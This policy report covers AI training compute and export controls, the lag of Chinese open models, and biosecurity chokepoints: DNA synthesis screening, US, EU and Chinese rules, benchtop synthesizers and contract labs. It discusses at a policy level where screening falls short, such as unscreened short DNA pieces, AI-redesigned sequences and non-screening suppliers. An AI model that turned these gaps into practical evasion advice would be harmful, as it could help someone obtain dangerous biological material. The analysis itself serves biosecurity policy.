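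Some of the progress came after pretraining, the large first stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at prediction after that stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

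Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss some capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. But a tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of progress at the sixfold rate.

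backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for treaties that depend on verifying compute. That may be too strong. Anthropic said "most", and another forum user pointed out that its very best models could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. A treaty can also set its threshold far lower, as MIRI's does. But a lower threshold brings back the problem of finding small clusters, and the disclosure suggests that governments have less time to solve it than they thought.

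### Why the largest owner of chips can stay ahead

The best counterargument is that efficiency also helps whoever has the most chips. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less to reach, from a performance effect, in which a given budget yields more performance. Suppose an American company has enough chips to train a model with 10²⁶ operations and a Chinese rival has enough for 10²⁵. If algorithms become six times as efficient, the Chinese company can train a model that used to need 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and the American company can train one that used to need 6 × 10²⁶. This brings the Chinese company closer to the American company's old model, but it still has only a tenth of the compute needed to match the new one.

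The figures from Ho and colleagues give a rough idea of how long such a lead lasts. In their units, the capability of the best models rises by 0.55 a year, and multiplying a model's compute by some ratio adds 0.168 times the natural logarithm of that ratio. If both companies use equally good algorithms and their compute grows at the same rate, then:

lag in years = 0.168 × ln(compute ratio) ÷ 0.55

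A company with a tenth of the leader's compute would be a little over eight months behind. Separate estimates from the three Llama families range from six to ten months. By these estimates, a government that deprived a rival of nine-tenths of its chips would delay each new capability by less than a year, but not prevent it. The government could keep the rival behind for as long as the difference in compute lasted.

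Whether that counts as success depends on the danger. A small lead can matter a great deal in a contest between armies or companies. But if the fear is that a chatbot will help someone make a pathogen, people can still use the weaker model even when another country has a better one. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their head start to build defences, but they doubt this would always work, because even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a biological agent designed with a worse one. The leader's advantage also shrinks as performance on a task nears its maximum. For example, computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further progress hardly matters.

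Tabarrok (2026) makes a commercial version of the same reply in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, arguing that open models are less of a threat than they seem because frontier models are also getting cheaper. This is convincing for ordinary customers, who want the best value, but an attacker may prefer a weaker model that nobody can monitor or withdraw.

### Running many copies and doing research

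Chips also determine how many copies of a model someone can run. A criminal group may need only one copy, which a few dozen chips can run. A government that wants AI to staff its ministries or search all its software for flaws needs millions of copies and the data centres to run them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the computing power shipped worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Even if both countries had identical models, the United States could run about seven times as many copies as China.

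AI research also needs compute, because developers test new ideas in many smaller training runs before a large one. McCandlish still calls compute an important foundation of research, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms. If that happens, the company with the most chips can run the most automated researchers, which should help it stay ahead. The algorithms these researchers discover would also make fixed thresholds go out of date faster. Chip controls might then become more useful for preserving a lead and less useful for keeping any particular capability out of reach.

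### The gap between Chinese open models and the best closed ones

In late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were a few months behind the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows every day until someone releases a better open model.

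Other measures give longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates an average of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but Epoch AI's average is similar, at about four months. In cybersecurity, Barry found a gap of six to seven months, with Z.AI's GLM-5.3 the best open model (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

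The gap fits both sides of the argument, because Chinese developers soon reach capabilities that were recently at the frontier but still have not caught up. Raschka's figures for earlier models show no steady trend, with DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind when it came out and Kimi K3 95 days behind. The lag is shorter than the roughly seven months that the formula predicts from a sevenfold difference in compute between the two countries. Distillation might explain some of this discrepancy, but so might the crudeness of the formula, which compares countries although individual companies train the models.

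It is much harder to say what export controls contributed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on December 3, almost twice as far as Kimi. No export control limits Amazon's supply of chips, so companies also fall behind, or choose not to release their best work, for other reasons. Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers had been able to buy any chip they wanted. Those developers might have taken the lead, in which case the controls have achieved more than a three-month gap suggests.

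Smuggling and overseas rentals also weakened the controls, and the rule against large rentals was two weeks old when Raschka made his comparison. The gap is therefore weak evidence of what strict controls could do. It also leaves out models that companies have not released, and it doesn't measure how many copies each side can run.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that efficient algorithms have already undermined chips as a chokepoint, citing DeepSeek as its main example. DeepSeek is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company used H800 chips, which the first version of the controls allowed. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. Its case is stronger against the idea that they could keep China from building advanced AI at all, since anyone can now download a Chinese model that matches the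 best closed model on sale three months ago.

A delay of a few months is valuable if people can use the time to prepare. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. Closed models had comparable cyber skills about half a year earlier, which gave software companies time to use them to find flaws and to deliver fixes faster. Half a year is far less useful for developing a vaccine or replacing the equipment in a power grid, which can take years.

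## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the people who place them, before a company makes or ships the material. A person who gets biological advice from an AI model still has to turn that advice into physical material, and DNA companies are among the few outsiders who can see what that person is trying to make. In November 2026 the White House made screening a condition of federal research funding, but it is still voluntary in most of the world.

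### What happens to an order

Suppose a university biologist wants a viral gene for vaccine research. She sends a company the gene's sequence, written in letters that stand for the four kinds of nucleotide, the units of DNA. The company's software compares her order with databases of genetic code from regulated pathogens and finds a sequence of concern, which is a stretch of code linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

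The match doesn't show that she is dangerous, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests often need DNA from harmful organisms. The company has to find out who she is and what she wants the DNA for. According to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, governments and industry increasingly agree on two levels of checks. Companies verify every customer's identity, and if an order contains a sequence of concern, they also verify that the customer is a legitimate user with a legitimate purpose.

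An employee therefore confirms that the biologist works at the university, that she has a university email address and that neither she nor the university is on a sanctions list. The employee also looks for publications or patents on related work, and may ask her for a grant award or a biosafety approval. Someone at the company then decides whether to ship the order, refuse it or ask for more information.

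If the company still has concerns, it can report the customer to the authorities, which in the United States usually means the FBI. It should also keep a record of the customer and the sequence, even if it ships the order. A refusal alone leaves a malicious customer free to try another company. A report can start an investigation, and stored records let investigators review earlier orders that seemed harmless at the time.

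### Why advocates put DNA first

IFP ranked synthetic DNA above more than 200 other places to intervene, partly because an order shows what the customer wants to make. DNA is also harder to avoid than most inputs. If a government restricted a specialised type of laboratory animal, for example, an attacker could choose a pathogen that didn't require it.

Price no longer stops many people from buying synthetic DNA. Building the poliovirus genome from scratch cost $300,000 in 2002, while the equivalent material now costs less than $1,000, according to IFP. But long, accurate DNA is still difficult to make, because it requires sophisticated chemistry or enzymes and careful quality control. Only about 200 companies sell DNA long enough to contain a whole gene. About 33% of them are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union.

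The market for shorter pieces is less concentrated. IFP says it has up to five times as many manufacturers, and a short piece gives a screener less information. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 700 DNA and RNA providers worldwide, of which only a small fraction can be publicly identified as screening orders. The true share is probably higher, because others may screen without advertising it.

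### How many companies need to screen

Screening by one company does little to stop a customer who can buy from another that doesn't screen. IFP worked with Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity expert, to model how many companies would have to screen orders to make a real difference.

In their model, a malicious buyer goes through a series of steps, each with its own probability. Fear of being caught may stop the buyer from ordering, or the police may intervene first. Otherwise the buyer chooses a company, perhaps knowing whether it screens. A company that screens may miss the order, or catch it and report the buyer. A buyer who is refused but neither arrested nor discouraged can try again.

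According to IFP's model, patchy screening would achieve almost nothing. Raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% would make little difference, but protection would improve rapidly once the share passed 50 to 60%. IFP wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, though it describes 80% as a target rather than a threshold. IFP published the model's steps but not its probabilities, and offers the full model on request.

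A much simpler calculation helps to explain the result. Suppose a buyer picks one company at random, without knowing which ones screen, and places one order:

chance of stopping the order = coverage × effectiveness

Coverage is the share of companies that screen, and effectiveness is the share of dangerous orders sent to those companies that they catch. If effectiveness is 90%, screening stops 18% of dangerous orders when coverage is 20% (0.2 × 0.9) and 72% when coverage is 80% (0.8 × 0.9).

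This formula gives a straight line, so the first few companies to start screening help as much as the last few. Retries change that. If a refusal had no consequences, a buyer could keep going until an order went through. Even at 80% coverage, the chance of stopping five orders in a row would be only 0.72⁵, or 19%. Refusals have to end some attempts altogether, because the police find the buyer or the buyer gives up. If *s* is the chance of stopping each order and *r* is the share of refusals that end the attempt, then:

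chance of stopping the buyer = *sr* ÷ (1 − *s* + *sr*)

The table uses invented values of *r* to show how this works. The last column again covers a single order, but assumes a 50% chance that the buyer can identify a company that doesn't screen.

| Companies that screen | One blind order | Retries, half of refusals end the attempt | Retries, a fifth of refusals end the attempt | One order, buyer may know who screens |
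|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 10% | 4% | 9% |
| 50% | 45% | 29% | 14% | 23% |
| 80% | 72% | 56% | 34% | 36% |

When refused buyers can try again, each equal increase in screening coverage stops more buyers than the one before. If half of refusals end the attempt, raising coverage from 20% to 50% stops another 19% of buyers, and raising it from 50% to 80% stops another 27%. The table also shows that reporting matters a great deal. At 80% coverage, screening stops 56% of buyers if half of refusals end the attempt, but only 34% if a fifth do.

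Stored records should make it easier to catch a buyer after a company refuses an order or wrongly ships one. At 80% coverage, a single blind order has a 72% chance of being stopped and an 8% chance of getting past a company that screens, which would still have the buyer's details. There is a 20% chance that the order goes to a company that doesn't screen and may not keep useful records. At 20% coverage, that chance rises to 80%.

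Keeping secret which companies screen matters just as much as how many do. Unless every company screened, a buyer who always knew which ones didn't could order from them and never be stopped. IFP therefore opposes public lists of companies that screen, even though a company might like to advertise that it does. It prefers national laws, because a buyer then has to assume that any company in the country may be screening.

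### Does the LoJack comparison hold up?

IFP's main real-world evidence for partial coverage is LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helped police find stolen cars. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998), the original study, supports the central claim, finding that car theft fell sharply where LoJack was available. Other crime hardly changed, which suggests that thieves didn't simply switch to burglary.

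NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reports that after LoJack arrived, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. It fell less outside the central cities. These figures are total changes, so other causes may explain part of each decline.

Their working paper of the same title contrasts LoJack with visible precautions such as deadbolts and barbed wire, which may push criminals towards people who don't have them. This is a good argument for keeping buyers uncertain about which DNA companies screen, since criminals could otherwise order from a company that openly doesn't.

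However, LoJack is poor evidence about how many companies need to screen. It reportedly worked when fewer than 2% of cars had it, whereas in IFP's own model even 20% coverage of DNA companies does almost nothing. This is probably because car thieves steal repeatedly. If 2% of cars have a transmitter, a thief who steals 100 cars has an 87% chance of taking at least one with a transmitter (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Someone seeking dangerous DNA would place far fewer orders, so each order needs a much higher chance of being caught.

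### What tests have found

Much of the evidence that DNA companies screen badly is secret. Researchers argued over the methods of a 2025 study in which many companies shipped potentially dangerous material without adequate checks. IFP's authors helped with one unpublished study and reviewed the evidence from two others, and say these confirm that screening across the industry is inadequate. Keeping the details secret is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking that conclusion.

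Tests showed that AI design tools could alter some sequences of concern so that screening software missed them. Developers then updated the software. In laboratory tests, a few harmless proteins altered in a similar way didn't reliably keep working. In June 2026, IFP therefore considered AI-designed sequences a less urgent problem than companies that didn't screen at all.

By November, some of the same people sounded more worried. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, an update from Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote that checking only gene-length orders was no longer enough, and warned that AI agents may make many existing checks inadequate without further fixes. Sentinel Bio, one of the main champions of screening, is working on better software and on checks for shorter pieces of DNA, but has said it might give screening a lower priority if the method becomes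 less robust.

### What screening costs, and why companies skip it

DNA companies began screening orders voluntarily in the 2000s, and several formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. The US government issued its first guidance, also voluntary, in 2010, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Many large companies now screen, but each pays the whole cost of its screening while everyone else shares the benefit, and competitors that skip the checks can charge less. The danger can also seem remote, because there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

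Checking the customer costs more than checking the sequence. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites British estimates that, for gene-length orders, companies spend an average of about £0.10 per order on checking the sequence and £0.95 on checking the customer. For an order that contains a sequence of concern, the figures rise to £0.53 and £73. These estimates imply that companies flag at most a little over 1% of orders, because customer checks on that share, at £73 each, would account for the entire £0.95 average.

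Acelas and colleagues tested whether AI could make these checks cheaper. They collected 41 profiles based on real researchers and gave each an imaginary order for a sequence of concern. Five language models and two human experts then did the routine work of confirming the customer's employer, type of institution and email address, searching sanctions lists and looking for related scientific work.

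The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly decided whether to raise a concern 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the humans, which is effectively a tie given the small sample. But using Gemini was much cheaper. The humans took an average of 15.6 minutes per customer, which costs $14.04 at $54 an hour. Gemini's research cost about 10 cents per customer, and the time a person spent reviewing it and deciding what to do cost another $1.08, for a total of $1.18.

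A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so a check by hand adds 7 to 20% to the price and a check with AI adds less than 2%. That could remove much of the excuse for not screening. But neither figure includes the cost of writing to the customer for more documents and checking the replies, which may partly explain why the British estimate for a flagged order is so much higher.

There are other reasons to be cautious about this result. The two human screeners were co-authors of the study, not professional screeners, and one of them builds software of this kind for DNA companies. The researchers also chose customers with publications, patents or other public records, who are easier to screen. Students, technicians and new companies often have less information about them online. Acelas and colleagues warn that such customers may face longer delays, particularly in poorer countries, and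 they want a person to keep making the final decision.

For society, screening looks like a good investment. IFP cites British research which estimated that mandatory screening in the UK would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, or a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years. This implies costs of about £60 million a year and benefits of about £210 million. The benefits come from avoiding the deaths, illness and economic damage of a pandemic, so the estimate depends on guesses about how likely an attack is and how often screening would prevent it. Even if the benefits were a third of the estimate, they would slightly exceed the costs.

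### The White House policy of November 2026

The Biden administration's 2024 framework told researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened orders. It let companies declare their own compliance, and later tests showed that some screened badly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days. The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), came out on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late.

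NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesizers, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- screen orders of 50 nucleotides or more, using a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
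- verify its customers;
- report suspicious orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test the screening services and the suppliers. The screening services must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, so a supplier can't hide a suspicious order.

The penalties fall mainly on the institutions that buy DNA. If they violate the policy, they can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's mistake can count against a whole university, so universities have a strong reason to control where their staff buy DNA. The policy also links compliance to the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

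The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Under the older framework, companies were due to start screening pieces as short as 50 nucleotides in October 2026, down from an earlier minimum of 200, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The new policy has much better enforcement, but replacing the older framework has delayed screening of these shorter pieces by about a year.

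The certification scheme may also weaken the secrecy that IFP considers essential. Thousands of laboratories will need to know which suppliers they can use, so the names will be hard to keep private, and a malicious buyer could avoid certified companies. Some uncertified companies will also screen, which preserves a little uncertainty, but a law covering every supplier would preserve much more.

### What Esvelt and Gronvall think is missing

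Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who has long warned about engineered pandemics, welcomed the policy as a start but criticised its 50-nucleotide minimum for screening, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. Shorter pieces don't have to be screened, and people can join them into longer ones.

Some screening tools can already check shorter pieces of DNA with few false alarms, according to IFP, so NIST might be able to lower the minimum length later. But a lower minimum would cover many more manufacturers, and companies would still have to pool their records, ideally without revealing their customers' research.

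Esvelt also pointed out that the policy covers only buyers with federal funding. An estimated 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States receives none. More importantly, someone planning an attack is unlikely to have a federal grant. The policy can stop such a person only if suppliers extend their checks to all customers, which Esvelt hopes they will do.

Many suppliers will probably screen their private customers too, because running two systems would be awkward. IFP spoke to at least one German company that bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to remain eligible for American grants. But NTI notes that the policy doesn't require suppliers to screen private customers, and that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to join.

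Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, worries that the policy focuses on synthetic DNA and leaves open other routes to a dangerous pathogen. Scientists can modify DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. She thinks screening is necessary but wants more money for vaccines, hospital preparations and other measures that would help in any pandemic, including a natural one.

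IFP agrees that vaccines and protective equipment are the long-term answer, but replies that they take years to develop and deliver. Low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies of COVID-19 vaccines, even though that was the fastest vaccine campaign in history. Screening could make an attack less likely in the meantime. These positions don't conflict much unless governments treat screening as a reason to spend less on everything else. Sentinel Bio has started a programme on other physical chokepoints, which partly answers Gronvall's first concern.

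The most immediate worry is that NIST may not be able to do all this work. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. Esvelt expects university biosafety staff to have a heavy workload too. If NIST can't test suppliers properly, the government will have to rely on the suppliers' own assurances again.

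### Bills in Congress and the open letter

A future president could withdraw NSTM-6, as President Trump withdrew the order behind the 2024 framework. Congress could make screening permanent and extend it to private buyers. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would cover any company, foreign or domestic, that makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, as well as sellers of synthesis machines.

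The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would have to review them at least every two years. It would audit companies and test them at random intervals with simulated malicious orders. Companies that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem. After that, a court could order a company to pay up to $750,000 or an individual to pay up to $500,000. The bill would also create a shared system for detecting suspicious combinations of orders across companies, which would address part of Esvelt's criticism.

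To limit the burden on scientists, the bill would allow faster reviews for universities with a good record and exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) warn that regulation could still favour large companies, which can more easily afford to comply. They suggest that clear public standards and a competitive market in screening services would help smaller companies compete.

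A separate House bill, H.R. 10197, has been with the Energy and Commerce Committee since August 31, 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and also cover sales to foreign customers. It hopes the result will become law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce both bills if the current Congress doesn't pass them.

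Mandatory screening has unusually wide support. IFP and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), another think tank, organised an open letter, published on June 3, 2026, that called on lawmakers to require screening and recordkeeping (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). The signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Esvelt and Endy also signed, as did Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI hype.

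AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that another industry would have to operate. But executives of several DNA companies, which would bear much of the cost, also signed. Those companies would benefit too, because a law would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks.

The letter calls the evidence on present-day biological risks from AI "genuinely mixed" and bases its case for screening partly on concerns that scientists had long before chatbots existed. It doesn't present DNA screening as a replacement for rules on AI models.

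### Europe, Britain, New Zealand and China

The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. The proposal would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, whoever the customer is. National authorities would audit companies according to risk. Fines could reach 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue, which for a large company could far exceed the $750,000 maximum in the Senate bill. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027.

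The UK published voluntary screening guidance for companies and their customers in October 2024. The government has since called mandatory screening a priority, according to IFP. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would require screening, but it has stalled because of disagreements over its rules on genetically modified organisms.

China has more companies that make gene-length DNA than any other country but no national screening policy. Some of the largest Chinese companies belong to the international consortium and say they follow its standards. Mehta and Hopkins warn that distrust between the United States and China makes it harder to share information about suspicious customers, which companies need when someone tries several suppliers in different countries.

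American law could influence companies abroad even without a treaty. US buyers make an estimated 30 to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, so many foreign companies will want to meet American standards. Mehta and Hopkins, who made that estimate, think US rules could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. That may be too optimistic, because a malicious buyer can choose a company with no American customers.

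Effective screening depends heavily on China, where many of the companies are located. Laws in the United States and the EU would cover about 36% of the companies that sell gene-length DNA. If those companies caught 90% of dangerous orders and no others screened, a dangerous order sent to one company at random would have a 32% chance of being stopped. Adding China would raise coverage to 69% and the chance of stopping the order to 62%. Without a Chinese law, reaching IFP's 80% target would require many Chinese companies to screen, either voluntarily or to keep their American customers.

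## Laboratory machines, contract laboratories and biological materials

A laboratory with its own DNA synthesizer doesn't have to order DNA from companies that could screen the order. People can also hire another laboratory to do the work, or start from an existing biological sample. Governments already control parts of these routes, mostly under rules written before chatbots existed.

### Machines that make DNA on the bench

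A benchtop synthesizer builds DNA one nucleotide at a time from cartridges of chemicals. Researchers like these machines because they don't have to wait for DNA to be delivered. In 2024, IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* assumed an output limit of 120 base pairs and judged that it would be very hard to join such short pieces into a viral genome. But IFP expected enzymes and better automation to raise the limit quickly. Techniques for joining short pieces have also improved, according to Monrad and colleagues, so a limit on the length of DNA a machine can make offers less protection than it did.

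The Biden administration's 2024 framework covered sales of these machines. NSTM-6, the White House screening policy of November 2026, also covers what they do after the sale. NTI explains that a new machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. The whole policy applies only to buyers with federal funding, so a privately funded company can still buy a machine without this safeguard.

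### Screening, signature and sensors

*Towards Hardware-Governed Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (Srimokla and Petrie, April 2026) presents a preliminary three-layer design for a machine that would enforce such a rule.

The first is sequence screening. A security processor inside the machine compares the requested sequence with a database of hazards. Alternatively, the machine sends a scrambled version to an outside service, which can check it without learning what the laboratory is working on. Either method produces a digital record showing that a particular sequence passed.

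The second layer is a regulator's signature. The processor sends the regulator this record, the machine's identity and a new random number, and the regulator signs all three. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old approval. Before the run starts, the processor confirms that the sequence in the machine is the one the regulator approved. The regulator could also ask for proof of the operator's identity or estimate the machine's location by timing its replies, as with AI chips.

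Physical monitoring is the third layer. During the run, sensors check that the machine is making the approved sequence, and the processor stops the run if the readings don't match.

The signature layer would also give the regulator a record of every approved job, without revealing the sequence. Investigators could use it to check whether a particular machine had been approved to make a particular piece of DNA, so the design would help detect misuse as well as block it.

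Srimokla and Petrie borrowed the first two layers from work on AI chips, so they think much of the necessary hardware is nearly ready. The sensors need more new engineering. The design is meant to stop skilled hobbyists and small teams, and they accept that a well-resourced government could defeat it. It also can't stop someone who builds a synthesizer from scratch. Anyone who stole the regulator's secret key could approve anything, so Srimokla and Petrie suggest requiring signatures from several regulators.

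A fault at the regulator could stop a laboratory machine that needs permission for every job, just as it could stop a chip that needs a licence to keep working. Stopping a DNA synthesizer would have milder consequences, because the laboratory could order DNA by post instead.

### Offline machines and machines already sold

Many laboratories run their synthesizers without a constant internet connection. Srimokla and Petrie would let such a machine store a few approvals in advance, each for one sequence and with an expiry date. A later expiry date is more convenient for the laboratory but gives a thief longer to use a stolen machine. NSTM-6 allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. NIST therefore has to decide how much inconvenience to laboratories is acceptable, on top of its other new duties.

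Older machines are a bigger gap. Gigi Gronvall points out that the policy covers only new machines, although many older ones are already in use, according to 王. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back, and a laboratory with a working synthesizer has little reason to swap it for one that requires permission to use.

Regulators can also reach a synthesizer's owner through the supplies the machine uses up. According to a summary by the Center for Health Security (2024) at Johns Hopkins University, manufacturers were supposed to follow a 2024 framework by selling their proprietary reagents only to legitimate users, including people who had bought their machines before the framework existed, and by keeping track of machines that changed hands. Restricting reagent sales can work because owners have to keep buying cartridges, but it fails if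 another company sells compatible supplies.

Very few people are working on these problems. Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop machines essential to their 2030 goals for DNA screening, but as far as they can tell, nobody works on them full-time.

### Laboratories that work for other people

A contract research organisation runs experiments for customers, such as drug companies that need a compound tested. In an automated laboratory, sometimes called a cloud laboratory, the customer sends instructions over the internet and robots do much of the work. Both provide equipment and skill, which could make them valuable to someone who has a plan but can't carry it out.

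Contract laboratories can learn more about a customer than a DNA synthesis company can. They handle the samples, follow the procedure and often see the results, sometimes over several months. They can also stop halfway through if something looks wrong. But customers often keep the purpose of their work confidential, and a laboratory that does only one step may see nothing unusual. Growing cells for a vaccine, for example, looks much like growing them for any other project. Automation makes problems harder to notice because fewer people watch each job.

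A contract laboratory needs the same permits as any other laboratory to hold a dangerous pathogen, whoever the customer is. When it orders DNA, the supplier may screen the sequence but may see only the laboratory's name, not the customer's. For that reason, the Center for Health Security told DNA companies in its checklist to ask whether an order containing a sequence of concern was for a third party, and to check that party too. Otherwise, a contract laboratory's customer checks are largely commercial, such as whether the customer can pay. The United States has no general requirement for these laboratories to screen customers for biosecurity.

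Sentinel Bio wants to strengthen these checks. Monrad and colleagues describe a new programme that will start with contract and automated laboratories, plasmids and live pathogens. The two levels of checks that DNA companies use would be a sensible model. An automated laboratory could verify identities cheaply, since its customers already need accounts.

AI could eventually supply the judgement as well, by reading a robot's results and choosing what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested this with 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. It gave five AI agents the evidence available at the time and scored each agent's choice against the laboratory's own decision. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the scoring criteria.

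The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint could help, which suggests they often had the knowledge but failed to apply it. The scoring may be too harsh, because a scientist could reasonably have chosen a different experiment from the one in the records. Still, the results suggest that in September 2026 an automated laboratory and a leading AI agent couldn't reliably replace an experienced biologist.

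### Live pathogens, plasmids and export lists

In 1995 an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris obtained plague bacteria by post from a culture collection, which stores microbes and supplies them to scientists. Harris had falsely claimed to represent a laboratory. Staff became suspicious when he complained about the delivery time and alerted the authorities. A private citizen could legally own the bacteria, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress tightened the rules on transfers the next year.

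American laboratories must now register to hold listed pathogens and toxins, their staff need security checks, and each transfer between laboratories needs approval. Britain has a similar system under a 2001 law, which controls whether universities and other sites can obtain, store and work with certain pathogens, according to the UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. These rules make it much harder for an outsider to pose as a scientist, but they do less to stop insiders. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from a US Army scientist who worked with anthrax legally.

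A list also can't cover a pathogen that nobody has discovered or designed yet. Some listed pathogens occur in nature, and others exist as published genetic sequences, so permits for live samples work best alongside DNA screening.

Plasmids are harder to supervise. They are small rings of DNA that scientists use to carry genes into cells. Bacteria copy plasmids when they divide, so one sample can supply a laboratory for years. Most are harmless, everyday tools. Staff at a central collection know what each plasmid contains and which institution requested it, so it is reasonable to check customers there. But scientists also share plasmids directly with colleagues, and those exchanges may leave little record.

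More than 40 governments coordinate their export controls through the Australia Group, which formed in 1985 after Iraq used ordinary commercial suppliers to build chemical weapons. Members agree on lists of items that should need an export licence, and each enforces them through its own law. The biological lists cover dangerous pathogens and toxins, some of their genetic material, and equipment such as large fermenters.

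The equipment list includes automated machines that can make DNA longer than 1,500 base pairs. A machine with the limit of 120 in IFP's 2024 study would fall far below that threshold, so the control wouldn't cover it. The lists apply only to exports, so they don't affect a buyer in the same country as the seller. China and Russia aren't members, although both have their own export controls.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) calls DNA synthesis controls and export controls the main safeguards against making harmful biological agents from scratch. It warns that the people who oversee these controls lack the information and enforcement capacity to keep up as making such agents becomes technically easier.

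### Why ordinary equipment is a poor control point

Licensing the rest of the laboratory would work badly, even if DNA machines need controls, as the four questions from the start of this report show.

| Input | Is it necessary? | Are there few suppliers? | Can authorities follow it? | Can they recognise harmful use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchtop synthesizer | No, people can order DNA | Yes | New machines, if makers keep records | Often, from the sequence |
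| Contract laboratory | No, for people with skills and equipment | No, but few are highly automated | Yes, through job records | Sometimes, from the procedure |
| Listed pathogen | For some routes | Few legal holders, but some natural sources | Between registered laboratories | Partly, because few people need it |
| Plasmid | For some routes | No | From central collections | Partly, from its sequence |
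| Centrifuge or incubator | Usually | No | No | No |

Centrifuges, which spin samples to separate their contents, and incubators, which keep cells warm, are the hardest items on the list to do without. They fail every other test for the same reasons pipettes do, because many companies make them, they are sold second-hand, and almost all of their use is ordinary. Licensing them would mean registering a huge number of harmless owners and would still miss the equipment people already had.

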